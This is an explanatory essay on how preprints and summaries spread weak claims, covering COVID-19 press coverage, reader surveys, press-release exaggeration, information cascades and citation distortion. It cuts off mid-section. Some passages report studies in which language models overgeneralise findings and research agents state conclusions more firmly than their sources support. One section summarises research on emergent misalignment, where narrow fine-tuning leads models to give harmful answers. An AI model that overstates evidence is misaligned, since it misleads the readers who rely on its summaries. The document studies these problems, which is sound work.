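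The press often covered different papers from the ones scientists cited. Among COVID-19 preprints, the rank correlation between news stories and citations was 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship between them. Of the preprints in the top ten for tweets, news stories or blog posts, only one was also among the ten most cited. There is little evidence on whether preprints were actually used. Fraser and colleagues found that 52 of the 81 policy documents on COVID-19 they collected from two European bodies and the World Health Organization cited at least one preprint. A citation in a policy document is closer to use than a tweet is, though the preprint may not have changed the policy.

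### How often stories gave a warning

From March 2020, bioRxiv and medRxiv used a banner to ask the press not to report preprints as established information. Fleerackers's doctoral thesis, *Unreviewed Science in the News* (2023), includes a 2021 study in which she and four colleagues examined how news outlets covered preprints. They selected the 100 COVID-19 preprints that online media mentioned most in the first months of the pandemic, and the 15 outlets that covered such preprints most. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, this narrowed more than 10,000 mentions to 457 stories.

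The researchers looked for four kinds of warning: the word "preprint", a statement that the work was unreviewed, a description of it as preliminary, and a remark that it needed verification. They found at least one in 57.5 per cent of the stories. The most common was a statement that the work was unreviewed (37.6 per cent), while 21.7 per cent used the word "preprint" and 10.1 per cent explained what a preprint is. Nearly one in five stories linked to a preprint without indicating that the link led to research.

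Stories about a preprint had almost ten times the odds of including a warning that other stories had. Based on the study's counts, about nine in ten of them included one, compared with half of the rest. So writers left the warning out more often when they mentioned a preprint in passing to support another point, which is also when readers are least likely to check the preprint.

Outlets differed widely too. *Wired* gave a warning in 88 per cent of its stories and the medical site Medscape in 87 per cent, but the *New York Times* did so in only 45 per cent. The figure was 41 per cent for The Conversation, where academics write the articles, and 32 per cent for Medium, where anyone can publish. Each of these outlets had only 15 to 41 stories, so the exact ranking means little. But The Conversation and Medium resemble informal explainers more than a newspaper does, and both gave warnings in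 fewer than half their stories.

Zeng (2023), in *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*, searched 468 news stories about preprints for terms such as "preprint", "peer review" and "early", and found none of them in 49 per cent. The true share without a warning was probably higher, because "early" could also refer to the early weeks of an outbreak. General news outlets used none of the terms in 57 per cent of their stories, compared with 24 per cent for medical and biological publications. Zeng wanted to study only preprints that never reached a journal, but the publication records came from late 2020, when many of these papers may still have been under review.

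The South African results were worse. Van Schalkwyk and Dudek classified how the 80 articles presented each of 114 preprints. For 59 per cent, the article gave no warning; for 24 per cent, it gave the label without explaining it; and for only 5 per cent, it clearly stated that the findings were provisional. They mention the decline of science desks in South African newsrooms, but as a reason local reporters used so few preprints.

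Although these rates look poor, reporters seem to have been more careful with pandemic preprints than with other preliminary research. Fleerackers cites earlier studies in which only about one news story in five mentioned that initial biomedical findings or conference results were uncertain or unverified.

### How journalists checked what they covered

A story without a warning may still have been carefully checked, unseen by readers. To learn about such checks, Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues (2022), in *Science in motion*, interviewed 19 health and science journalists in the second half of 2021. The journalists described weighing how much the public would benefit from hearing a result now against the risk of spreading something false. One journalist at the science site IFLScience asked whether readers could wait "six to eight weeks" for peer review, and said the site usually waited.

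That estimate was optimistic. Fraser and colleagues found that COVID-19 preprints took a median of 68 days, or nearly ten weeks, to appear in a journal, and they could count only those that had appeared by the end of October 2020. For preprints on other subjects, the median was 116 days.

When the journalists did cover an unreviewed paper, they read it sceptically, compared it with other evidence and asked scientists with no connection to the study for their opinion. They also relied on gut instinct. Fleerackers reports that they called this their "own peer review". A scientist who comments for a news story may well read the paper less closely than a referee would, but journalists who ask for comment at least show the claim to someone with no stake in it.

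Many of the journalists also felt they lacked the time or expertise to vet a preprint properly. All 19 worked for outlets with a strong interest in science, so general reporters on deadline probably did less vetting. The journalists may also have described their own practices too favorably. They said it was important to tell readers that a study was unreviewed, but the counts of published stories show how often writers failed to do so.

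### Did the practice last?

Fleerackers and colleagues reviewed the literature while the pandemic was still recent and could not tell whether journalists would keep using preprints. Alperin and colleagues later compared data up to the end of 2023 with a projection of the pre-pandemic trend. On that trend, preprints would have made up 2.4 per cent of the research that news outlets mentioned in January 2021, but the actual figure was 4.5 per cent. By the end of 2023, the projected figure had risen to 3.5 per cent, while the actual figure had fallen to 2.1 per cent.

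The researchers conclude that the pandemic taught journalists the dangers of unreviewed work. This fits the interviews, but the counts don't measure motives, and there are more ordinary explanations. The projection assumes that growth from before 2020 would have continued for another four years. The actual share at the end of 2023 was only slightly below the share projected for early 2021, so journalists may have stopped increasing their use of preprints without turning against them. Mentions of journal articles also fell, to 35 per cent below their own projection, which suggests that outlets were covering less research of every kind. Mentions of preprints fell much further, to 68 per cent below projection, so wariness may explain part of the drop.

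Coverage of bioRxiv and medRxiv together was 77 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend, while coverage of arXiv, the server most relevant to machine learning, matched its projection exactly. If journalists had become suspicious of preprints in general, coverage of arXiv would probably have fallen too. But the standard error on the arXiv estimate is 24 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a fall or rise of a third.

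### What readers make of the word "preprint"

In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) asked 1,702 people in the United States, about half of them university students, what "preprint" meant to them in a science story. The researchers accepted a definition as accurate if it mentioned that the paper had not been peer reviewed, that it was already public, or that no journal had published it yet. Only 28 per cent of the students and 10 per cent of the general public met this generous standard, and one participant thought the word meant "Easier for the reader to understand."

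Some of the participants had just read a news article that explained the term. The explanation improved the students' definitions but made no difference to those of the general public.

In April 2021, just as vaccines were becoming widely available to Americans, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues tested whether readers trust a study less after seeing the unfamiliar label "preprint" (*Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, 2023). They took a real news article about a preprint on vaccine side effects and efficacy and wrote four versions. Two mentioned that the study was a preprint and two did not. In each pair, one version hedged the findings, with words such as "may" and admissions of what the scientists did not know, and the other stated them without hedging. Each participant read one version.

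Calling the study a preprint had no effect, but hedging its findings did. Readers of the hedged versions trusted the scientists and the reporting less, and they were less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to have it. This is a problem for anyone who wants writers to be more cautious, because honest hedging may lose some of the reader's trust, while adding only the label keeps that trust but warns almost nobody. Readers also seem to have applied the hedges about one preprint to the decision to get vaccinated, for which there was far more evidence.

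Fleerackers and colleagues describe experiments by Wingen and colleagues in which five separate groups of participants found preprints as credible as reviewed papers. A brief note that the work had not been peer reviewed did not change this. Participants rated the preprints as less credible only when the note came with a longer description of what peer review involves. People seem unable to discount a study for lacking peer review if they don't know what it consists of.

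### How much do preprints change under review?

Whether readers should trust preprints less depends partly on how review changes them. Ratcliff and colleagues cite two comparisons of COVID-19 preprints with their later journal versions, which found that substantive changes to the evidence were uncommon, although authors often reduced the uncertainty during review. Fleerackers and colleagues likewise report that most preprints closely resemble their journal versions, though some papers reverse a conclusion or add new findings before publication.

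This is evidence against the view that preprints are mostly unreliable drafts, but it covers only the papers that reached a journal. Abdill and Blekhman (2019), in *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints*, found that journals had published two-thirds of the bioRxiv preprints from before 2017. *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021) gives a lower figure, 41 per cent, for preprints in general. Preprints that never reach a journal have no journal version to compare them with. They are probably weaker on average, though some authors simply move on to other work.

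A preprint can also pass through review unchanged because the referees missed the same mistake the authors did. The comparisons therefore measure how much review changes papers, not how often the papers are right, which is harder to find out.

### The HIV-inserts preprint

On 31 January 2020, researchers posted a bioRxiv preprint whose title began "Uncanny similarity of unique inserts in the 2019-nCoV spike protein". The new coronavirus, then called 2019-nCoV, uses its spike protein to enter human cells. The researchers reported that some stretches of this protein, which they considered unique to the new virus, resembled parts of two HIV proteins. According to Alperin and colleagues, the preprint suggested that humans might have engineered the virus.

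Resemblance over a short stretch of protein is weak evidence of a common origin. Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of six. Public databases hold protein sequences containing billions of amino acids, so a search for almost any run of six will turn up chance matches in many kinds of organism. A match with HIV is unsurprising when so many other organisms match too.

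Other scientists objected immediately. The preprint drew 129 comments on bioRxiv, and only two other COVID-19 preprints drew more. The authors withdrew it two days after posting it, according to Alperin and colleagues, or within three days, according to Fraser and colleagues. The median time from preprint to journal publication in the life sciences is more than five months, so open criticism was far faster here than peer review would have been.

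It was still too slow to contain the claim, which had already reached mainstream and alternative media, podcasts and discussion boards. By December 2020 the preprint had collected 16,608 tweets, the fourth-highest total for any COVID-19 preprint, along with 102 news stories and 25 blog posts. Zeng notes that some people cited it as evidence that the virus was a biological weapon. These totals do not separate believers from critics, however, and some of the 102 stories presumably reported the withdrawal. They show that a great many people heard about the preprint, but they can't show how many believed it. (How citations behave after a retraction is the subject of a later section.)

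Scientists criticised this preprint within days because it was alarming and widely read, so the episode doesn't show that readers usually catch errors that quickly. Only 15.9 per cent of COVID-19 preprints, and 3.1 per cent of preprints on other subjects, received any comment on their server. A duller preprint with an equally bad mistake would probably have gone unchallenged.

### Does any of this apply to machine learning?

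Most people who read about a new alignment method are researchers or engineers. They presumably know that a preprint is unreviewed, so the general public's confusion should be rare among them. But when almost every new paper in a field is a preprint, the label does not help these readers decide which papers to doubt.

Knowing what a preprint is doesn't ensure that a writer will warn readers about it either. The academics who write for The Conversation surely knew, but they warned their readers less than half the time. The finding about passing mentions may apply best to machine-learning tutorials. A tutorial on training language models might name a dozen techniques and link each to a preprint, much as a news story links to a study to support a single sentence. The writer has no particular reason to stop and explain that a given technique has been tested only by its inventors.

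The strongest reason to expect machine learning to do better is that a researcher who doubts a training method can often download the code and try it on a small model the same afternoon. Nobody who read about a COVID-19 drug trial could repeat it at home. A quick test will expose a method that plainly fails, but it is less likely to expose one that works a little worse than the paper claims or works only at certain settings, because detecting those problems takes many careful runs and, for large models, a lot of money.

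The absence of a journalist has both benefits and drawbacks in machine learning. Specialist explainers often understand a method better than any reporter could, and authors can answer questions directly under a post. But the journalists in the interviews tried to get an opinion from a scientist unconnected to the study, and newsletter writers have no such custom. Curators often share a paper within a day of its release, so they hardly have time to ask anyone.

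A doctor who waits some months can often check a preprint's conclusions against the journal version. This check is less useful in machine learning, because many researchers have already chosen their methods by then.

The HIV-inserts case suggests that errors may be found fastest in the claims that get the most attention. If so, researchers should quickly find a mistake in the central claim of a famous alignment preprint, but a mistake in a detail that everyone copies and nobody discusses, such as one line of a loss function, could last for years. A large audience would not help much, because the readers would be looking at other parts of the paper.

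The labelling experiments also hint that a useful warning for this audience might name the missing test, since participants became more sceptical only once they learned what peer review would have involved. A tutorial on a training method could include a sentence stating, for example, that nobody outside the original team has yet run the method on a different model. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding the sentence to half the copies of a tutorial, chosen at random, and counting how many readers of each version go on to use the method in their own code.

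## What gets lost when a paper is summarised by a person or a language model?

A writer can correctly label a paper as a preprint and still misreport its findings. Three mistakes are especially common when people or language models summarise a paper, and all three make a result look broader or more certain than it was.

A summary can drop the conditions of a result. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The researchers concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without changing their body-mass index. The language model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo,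 and adds a safety claim that was not in the researchers' conclusion.

A summary can also present a correlation as a cause. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a correlation between drinking more wine and having a disease. Wine might raise the risk, but the disease might also lead people to drink, or wine drinkers might differ from other people in some other way that affects their health. A headline saying that wine increases the risk gives only the first explanation.

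Finally, a summary can turn one study's result into a general truth. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine did. ChatGPT's summary was that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, which sounds like a fact about everyone.

One sentence can contain several of these mistakes. Researchers found that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o's summary was that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a cause. Summaries of training methods can easily go wrong in the same way. If a method's inventors report that it beat PPO on two datasets with one small model, shortening this to "it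 beats PPO" both drops the conditions and turns a past result into a general claim.

### Where exaggeration enters

Sumner and colleagues checked whether the exaggeration in science news, often blamed on reporters, was already in the press release. They collected 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles and 668 news stories about the same studies. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the article, whether or not the article was right. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale on which "might increase" ranks below "can increase", and "increases" ranks highest.

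| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures imply that about seven in ten of the stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a release that was already exaggerated. For studies of animals and cells, the share was more than eight in ten.

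The study is correlational, as Sumner and colleagues point out, and a press officer and a reporter may misread some articles in the same way independently. But reporters rely on releases, and scientists usually help to draft and approve them, so much of the exaggeration probably enters while the researchers still control the wording. Exaggerated releases also got little extra coverage. Of those with exaggerated causal claims, 57 per cent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

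Machine-learning researchers rarely need a press office, because they can announce a preprint in their own thread or blog post. If curators and newsletter writers rely on these announcements as reporters rely on press releases, exaggerations are easiest to prevent in the researchers' own posts.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether better-worded press releases lead to better news. The researchers randomly assigned 312 draft releases from nine British press offices to four groups. For the first group, they suggested causal wording that fitted the evidence, such as "may" for a correlational study. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a trivial synonym change. The press offices could refuse any of these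 changes.

News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the press release's causal wording and in 52 per cent when they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from the group that received both suggestions. The main claims in the stories did not improve significantly.

The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because many press offices had already become more careful and others rejected the suggestions. In the final releases on observational studies, 76 per cent of headlines were suitably cautious with the suggestions and 70 per cent without them. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their wording instead of by random group, the gap in news headlines was much wider, with 60 per cent cautious after cautious releases and 32 per cent after the others. That gap may partly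 reflect other differences, since scientists who insist on careful releases may also write papers that are harder to misread.

News stories repeated explicit caveats less often. Even when the press release commented on cause and effect, only 20 per cent of stories did, and almost none did otherwise. Researchers' attempts to correct the causal wording of releases had no visible effect on coverage, with 55 per cent of releases attracting news stories either way. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that universities' causal claims became more careful after the 2014 study, although other pressures on press offices could have had the same effect.

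### Summaries by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and full medical articles from ten language models. They checked each text for three features: generics (statements such as "parental warmth is protective", which don't specify how many people they apply to), results in the present tense, and recommendations for action. They counted a text with at least one of these features as having a generalised conclusion, and a summary as overgeneralising if it had such a conclusion but the original did not.

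Six of the ten models produced generalised conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee then told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, and most did worse. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
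| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt may cause it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Summary length may also explain the effect. If a request for accuracy produces longer summaries, each has more sentences in which a generalisation could appear, and one is enough for the summary to count as generalised. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, worked better. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent compared with a setting of 0.7.

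Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with people using 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. Across 600 summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those for the experts' summaries. These experts set a high standard, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that university publicists might compare less favourably with the models.

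The study reports that LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise, but the number of texts that did so rose from 20 in 100 to 89 in 100, about four and a half times. The figure of 39 is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread. Odds divide the number of texts that have a feature by the number that lack it, so they rose from 20/80 to 89/11, a ratio of about 32 before statistical adjustment. The study's own abstract also describes the comparison with human experts as "nearly five times more likely", although 4.85 is a ratio of odds too.

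The advice to use Claude for summaries has a weaker basis than it seems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40, twice that of the original abstracts. The increase narrowly missed statistical significance, but that is poor evidence that the model adds nothing.

The results may not carry over to machine learning either. Of the 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals in the study, 88 already had a generalised conclusion. Machine-learning authors also tend to use the present tense, writing that a method "outperforms" its rivals. A summary of such a paper could hardly count as overgeneralising by this measure, even if it left out every model and dataset tested.

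### What happened to the study's own caveats

The 73 per cent figure in this study's abstract comes from a single model, LLaMA 3.3, summarising medical abstracts under the instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, opens with the statement that these models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. That sentence keeps the words "up to" but leaves out the model, the instruction and the type of text. "Inaccurate" is also stronger than the evidence, because Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a conclusion was broader than the original, not whether it was true.

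Live Science reported in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. Both figures come from the paper, but the comparison with experts covered only 600 summaries, all of medical articles, and did not include Llama.

PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* kept an important caveat, that the human summaries may not resemble those written for the public, but garbled it slightly. The story attributes the summaries to "expert audiences", when experts had written them for an expert audience.

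### Newer models, podcasts and videos

No direct repeat of the study has settled whether 2026 models still overgeneralise in this way, but related tests suggest they do. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined long research reports that a model wrote from many sources. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that is firmer or broader than the cited documents support. For each main claim, one software agent searches those documents for supporting evidence and another searches for limits and contradictions. A language model then groups the evidence by topic and scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

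In one example, a report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens, roughly as a language model generates words, looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, which turns noise into a picture. The report cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model whose images people preferred to those from a version of Stable Diffusion. But the same paper gives Emu3 a lower score than that version on a standard benchmark, which makes the choice less clear.

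About a quarter of the main claims by two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues regard as materially misleading. The share was about half for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. An agent told to look for limits will usually find some, so the differences between systems are more informative than the absolute rates. They also don't support the earlier advice to prefer Claude, though writing a report from many sources is a different task from summarising one abstract.

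One of the GPT-5.6 versions opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. A model that reads little beyond abstracts may start from an exaggerated version of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of a paper. Outside the social sciences and humanities, authors tended to make stronger claims in the abstract than in the discussion. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that language models may also exaggerate findings because they interpret generics (unquantified generalisations) more broadly than the scientists who wrote them intended.

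People still seem to write more faithful summaries than models, at least when they take care. In Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), readers compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. They rated the human summaries as more faithful and informative, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. This could mislead people who read quickly, because smoother text is easier to trust. Models may summarise numbers more reliably than claims. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators gave model-written summaries of clinical trials 2.73 out of 3 for their handling of statistics, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims.

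Software can also turn a paper into a podcast in which two artificial voices discuss it. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, generated scripts from 1,500 documents and had GPT-4o rate how well the source supported each turn of the conversation. Academic papers scored lowest of the five document types, averaging 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for policy reports. The models they tested are now old, and GPT-4o's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.63), so the ranking of document types is more reliable than the exact scores.

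For video, *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (Mondal, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic systems covered the right topics in the right order but often failed to explain the background or why a method works. Someone choosing a training method can better guess where it will stop working if they know why it works.

### An alignment example

All three mistakes are easy to make when summarising research on emergent misalignment. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions largely unrelated to that task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as "broad (yet uneven)" because it varies across test questions.

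A headline such as "One bad dataset turns a chatbot evil" would convey that the effect is broad but omit that it is uneven. A developer who believed the headline might ask a fine-tuned model five questions, get five decent answers and conclude that nothing was wrong, even though the model might answer other questions badly.

Zhang and colleagues also found that they could use a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. This does not establish that those activations cause the misalignment, or that changing them beforehand would prevent the harm. A summary could easily lose this distinction by saying that "the original model determines how misaligned it becomes".

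In another experiment they varied the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. On the one narrow fine-tuning task they tried, they found no strong runs that stayed better aligned while learning the task equally well. Summarising this as "learning schedules don't prevent emergent misalignment" would turn one unsuccessful search into a rule. Someone who read only that summary might never try a schedule that works.

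### When the explanation improves on the paper

Explainers can also add context that a paper's readers need. Grawitch uses the subtitle of *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a newsletter post on Peters and Chin-Yee's study, to say that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. Readers of the post see this reservation before any of the percentages. Peters and Chin-Yee make a similar concession in their paper, accepting that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful, but they leave it out of the abstract.

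Useful additions can look like errors to anyone who checks a summary only against its source. Google's NotebookLM generated a podcast about *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and the podcast mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. Dutta and colleagues count this as unfaithful because ChatGPT did not exist in 2017, but a newcomer would probably find it the most helpful remark in the episode. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in news-style summaries of scientific papers. Because the human writers had added accurate background, their summaries scored below the models' average when checkers could use only the paper as evidence, but recovered when checkers could consult outside sources.

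An explainer can also supply the reasoning that connects a method's parts. Mondal and colleagues compare two videos about a system that answers questions by searching through documents. One narrator goes through the slides and names each component. The other first describes the effort that ordinary searching wastes, then explains how the system predicts which passages are worth reading, and so why it can do less work without losing accuracy. The videos scored almost the same on two existing automatic measures (0.85 each on one, 0.87 and 0.88 on the other), although only the second video would help a viewer judge whether the method suits a new problem.

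## How does repetition make a weak claim look established?

Once a summary has dropped the conditions of a result, other people repeat the summary. A reader who sees the same claim in ten places may think there are ten pieces of evidence for it when there are only one or two. Economists have modeled how this can happen even when everyone reasons well, and a few researchers have traced real claims through citations to whatever data supports them.

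### How sensible people copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes the information cascade, in which it makes sense for people to follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. In one example, a journal referee learns that two other journals have rejected a paper and leans towards rejecting it too.

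Suppose researchers choose, one after another, between an old training method and a new one. Each has run a small private experiment that identifies the better method 70 per cent of the time. They can see which method earlier researchers chose, but not the results of their experiments. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a researcher goes with their own experiment.

The first researcher has only her own experiment to go on, so she follows its result. The second can infer that result from her choice. If his own result agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the evidence is tied and he follows his own. The first two choices therefore reveal both researchers' results.

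If the first two researchers both choose the new method, the third knows of two results in its favour. Even if her own experiment favours the old method, two of the three results favour the new one, so she picks it. She would have picked it whatever her experiment had shown, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He has the same two results plus his own, and he makes the same choice for the same reason, as does everyone after him. If the first two researchers disagree, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

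Both of the first two experiments are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases the process starts again with the next pair. The probability W that everyone ends up with the worse method is therefore

W = 0.09 + 0.42 × W, which gives W = 0.09/0.58, or about 16 per cent.

After ten researchers have chosen, the probability that a cascade has started is almost 99 per cent. If another thousand join, the chance that they are all wrong stays at 16 per cent, because their choices add no evidence. A majority vote among 11 people who judged independently would be wrong only about 8 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 would almost never be wrong.

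The chance of a wrong cascade depends heavily on how people break ties. In the original model, people with balanced evidence toss a coin, so a second researcher whose result contradicts the first's may still copy the first and start a cascade that rests on a single result. With the same 70 per cent experiments, this raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25 per cent. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who trust their own evidence slightly too much can therefore help the group.

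A field can be more likely to reach the wrong conclusion when a respected person goes first. Suppose everyone knows that the first researcher's experiment is right 71 per cent of the time, while all the others' are right 70 per cent of the time. Every later researcher then has slightly more reason to trust her result than their own, so the whole field follows one experiment and is wrong 29 per cent of the time. The 2021 survey mentions that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. In machine learning, the best-known accounts often post first.

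Cascades in the model are easy to break. The thousand followers are relying on two experiments, so one published result of the same quality supporting the opposite conclusion is enough to make the next researcher consider her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible case from a village in New Mexico, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from none in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse, which they could learn only by growing and eating it.

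The model leaves out the fact that researchers can publish their results as well as their choices. If everyone published results, the evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually settle on the better method. An explainer who runs a method and posts the outcome, good or bad, adds to that evidence, while one who only shares the paper adds another visible choice. But experiments cost money, and according to the 2021 survey, if private evidence is even a little expensive, people eventually stop gathering it and rely on what others have done.

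### Forty-eight unknown songs

A field has only one history, so nobody can check whether today's popular method would become popular again if researchers started over. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this problem by creating several histories. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

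In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality. It is 0 when every song does equally well and approaches 1 when a single song gets all the downloads. In the first experiment, with the songs in random order on a grid, seeing the counts raised it from 0.25 to 0.35. In the second, with the songs in a column and the most downloaded at the top, it was 0.51, compared with 0.20 for people who saw no counts. Some of that larger gap probably comes from the ordering, since people click more on whatever is at the top of a list.

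Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues call this "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" a cascade. Musical taste also has no right answer, whereas one training method can be better than another for a given purpose.

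Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The direct evidence for this is thin. Among people who saw no counts, the songs with the most tempting titles were not the ones that listeners most often downloaded. The better support is a simulation that treats trying and downloading as separate steps and comes close to the real results, although the researchers tuned its main setting to fit. Songs are also easier to judge than training methods. Anyone can judge a song in a few minutes, but a researcher who gets a mediocre result from a popular training method may well blame her own settings, so popularity could also affect whether researchers keep a method after trying it.

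Later experiments had different results on how long a false lead lasts. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the popularity counts, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. But *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019) describes an experiment with enough choices for each trial to settle, and the better option eventually won in every trial. The proposed mechanism is that some people choose what they think is best despite the counts, which shifts the counts and gives later participants less reason to follow the crowd.

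This is encouraging, but "eventually" may be too late for a training method. Topics in machine learning go out of fashion so quickly that researchers could drop a weak method without finding out it was weak.

### One claim and 220,553 paths

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single medical claim through the literature. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether β amyloid or its precursor is abnormally present in the fibres. Those papers contained 675 citations on the point.

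He treated the papers as points and the citations as arrows between them, then counted the paths. If paper C cites B and B cites A, there are three paths: C to B, B to A, and C to A through B. He found 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 critical of it.

A large number of citation paths, or chains of one or more citations, is less impressive than it sounds because paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers each cite all the earlier ones, they contain 45 citations and 1,013 paths. With twenty papers, there are 190 citations and more than a million paths. A true claim that many people repeat would also have a huge number of paths, so it is more useful to look at where the paths lead.

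Greenberg compared ten papers that reported experimental data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six contradicted or weakened the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical biopsy section.

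Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so dislike of a rival laboratory doesn't explain the gap. Other researchers published no rebuttal of the critical data and mostly just didn't mention them.

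Amplification is the growth of a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. One review lay on 63 per cent of citation paths, or chains of citations, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95 per cent. From 1996 to 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold.

Invention is the creation of apparent facts through citation. Greenberg distinguishes several forms:

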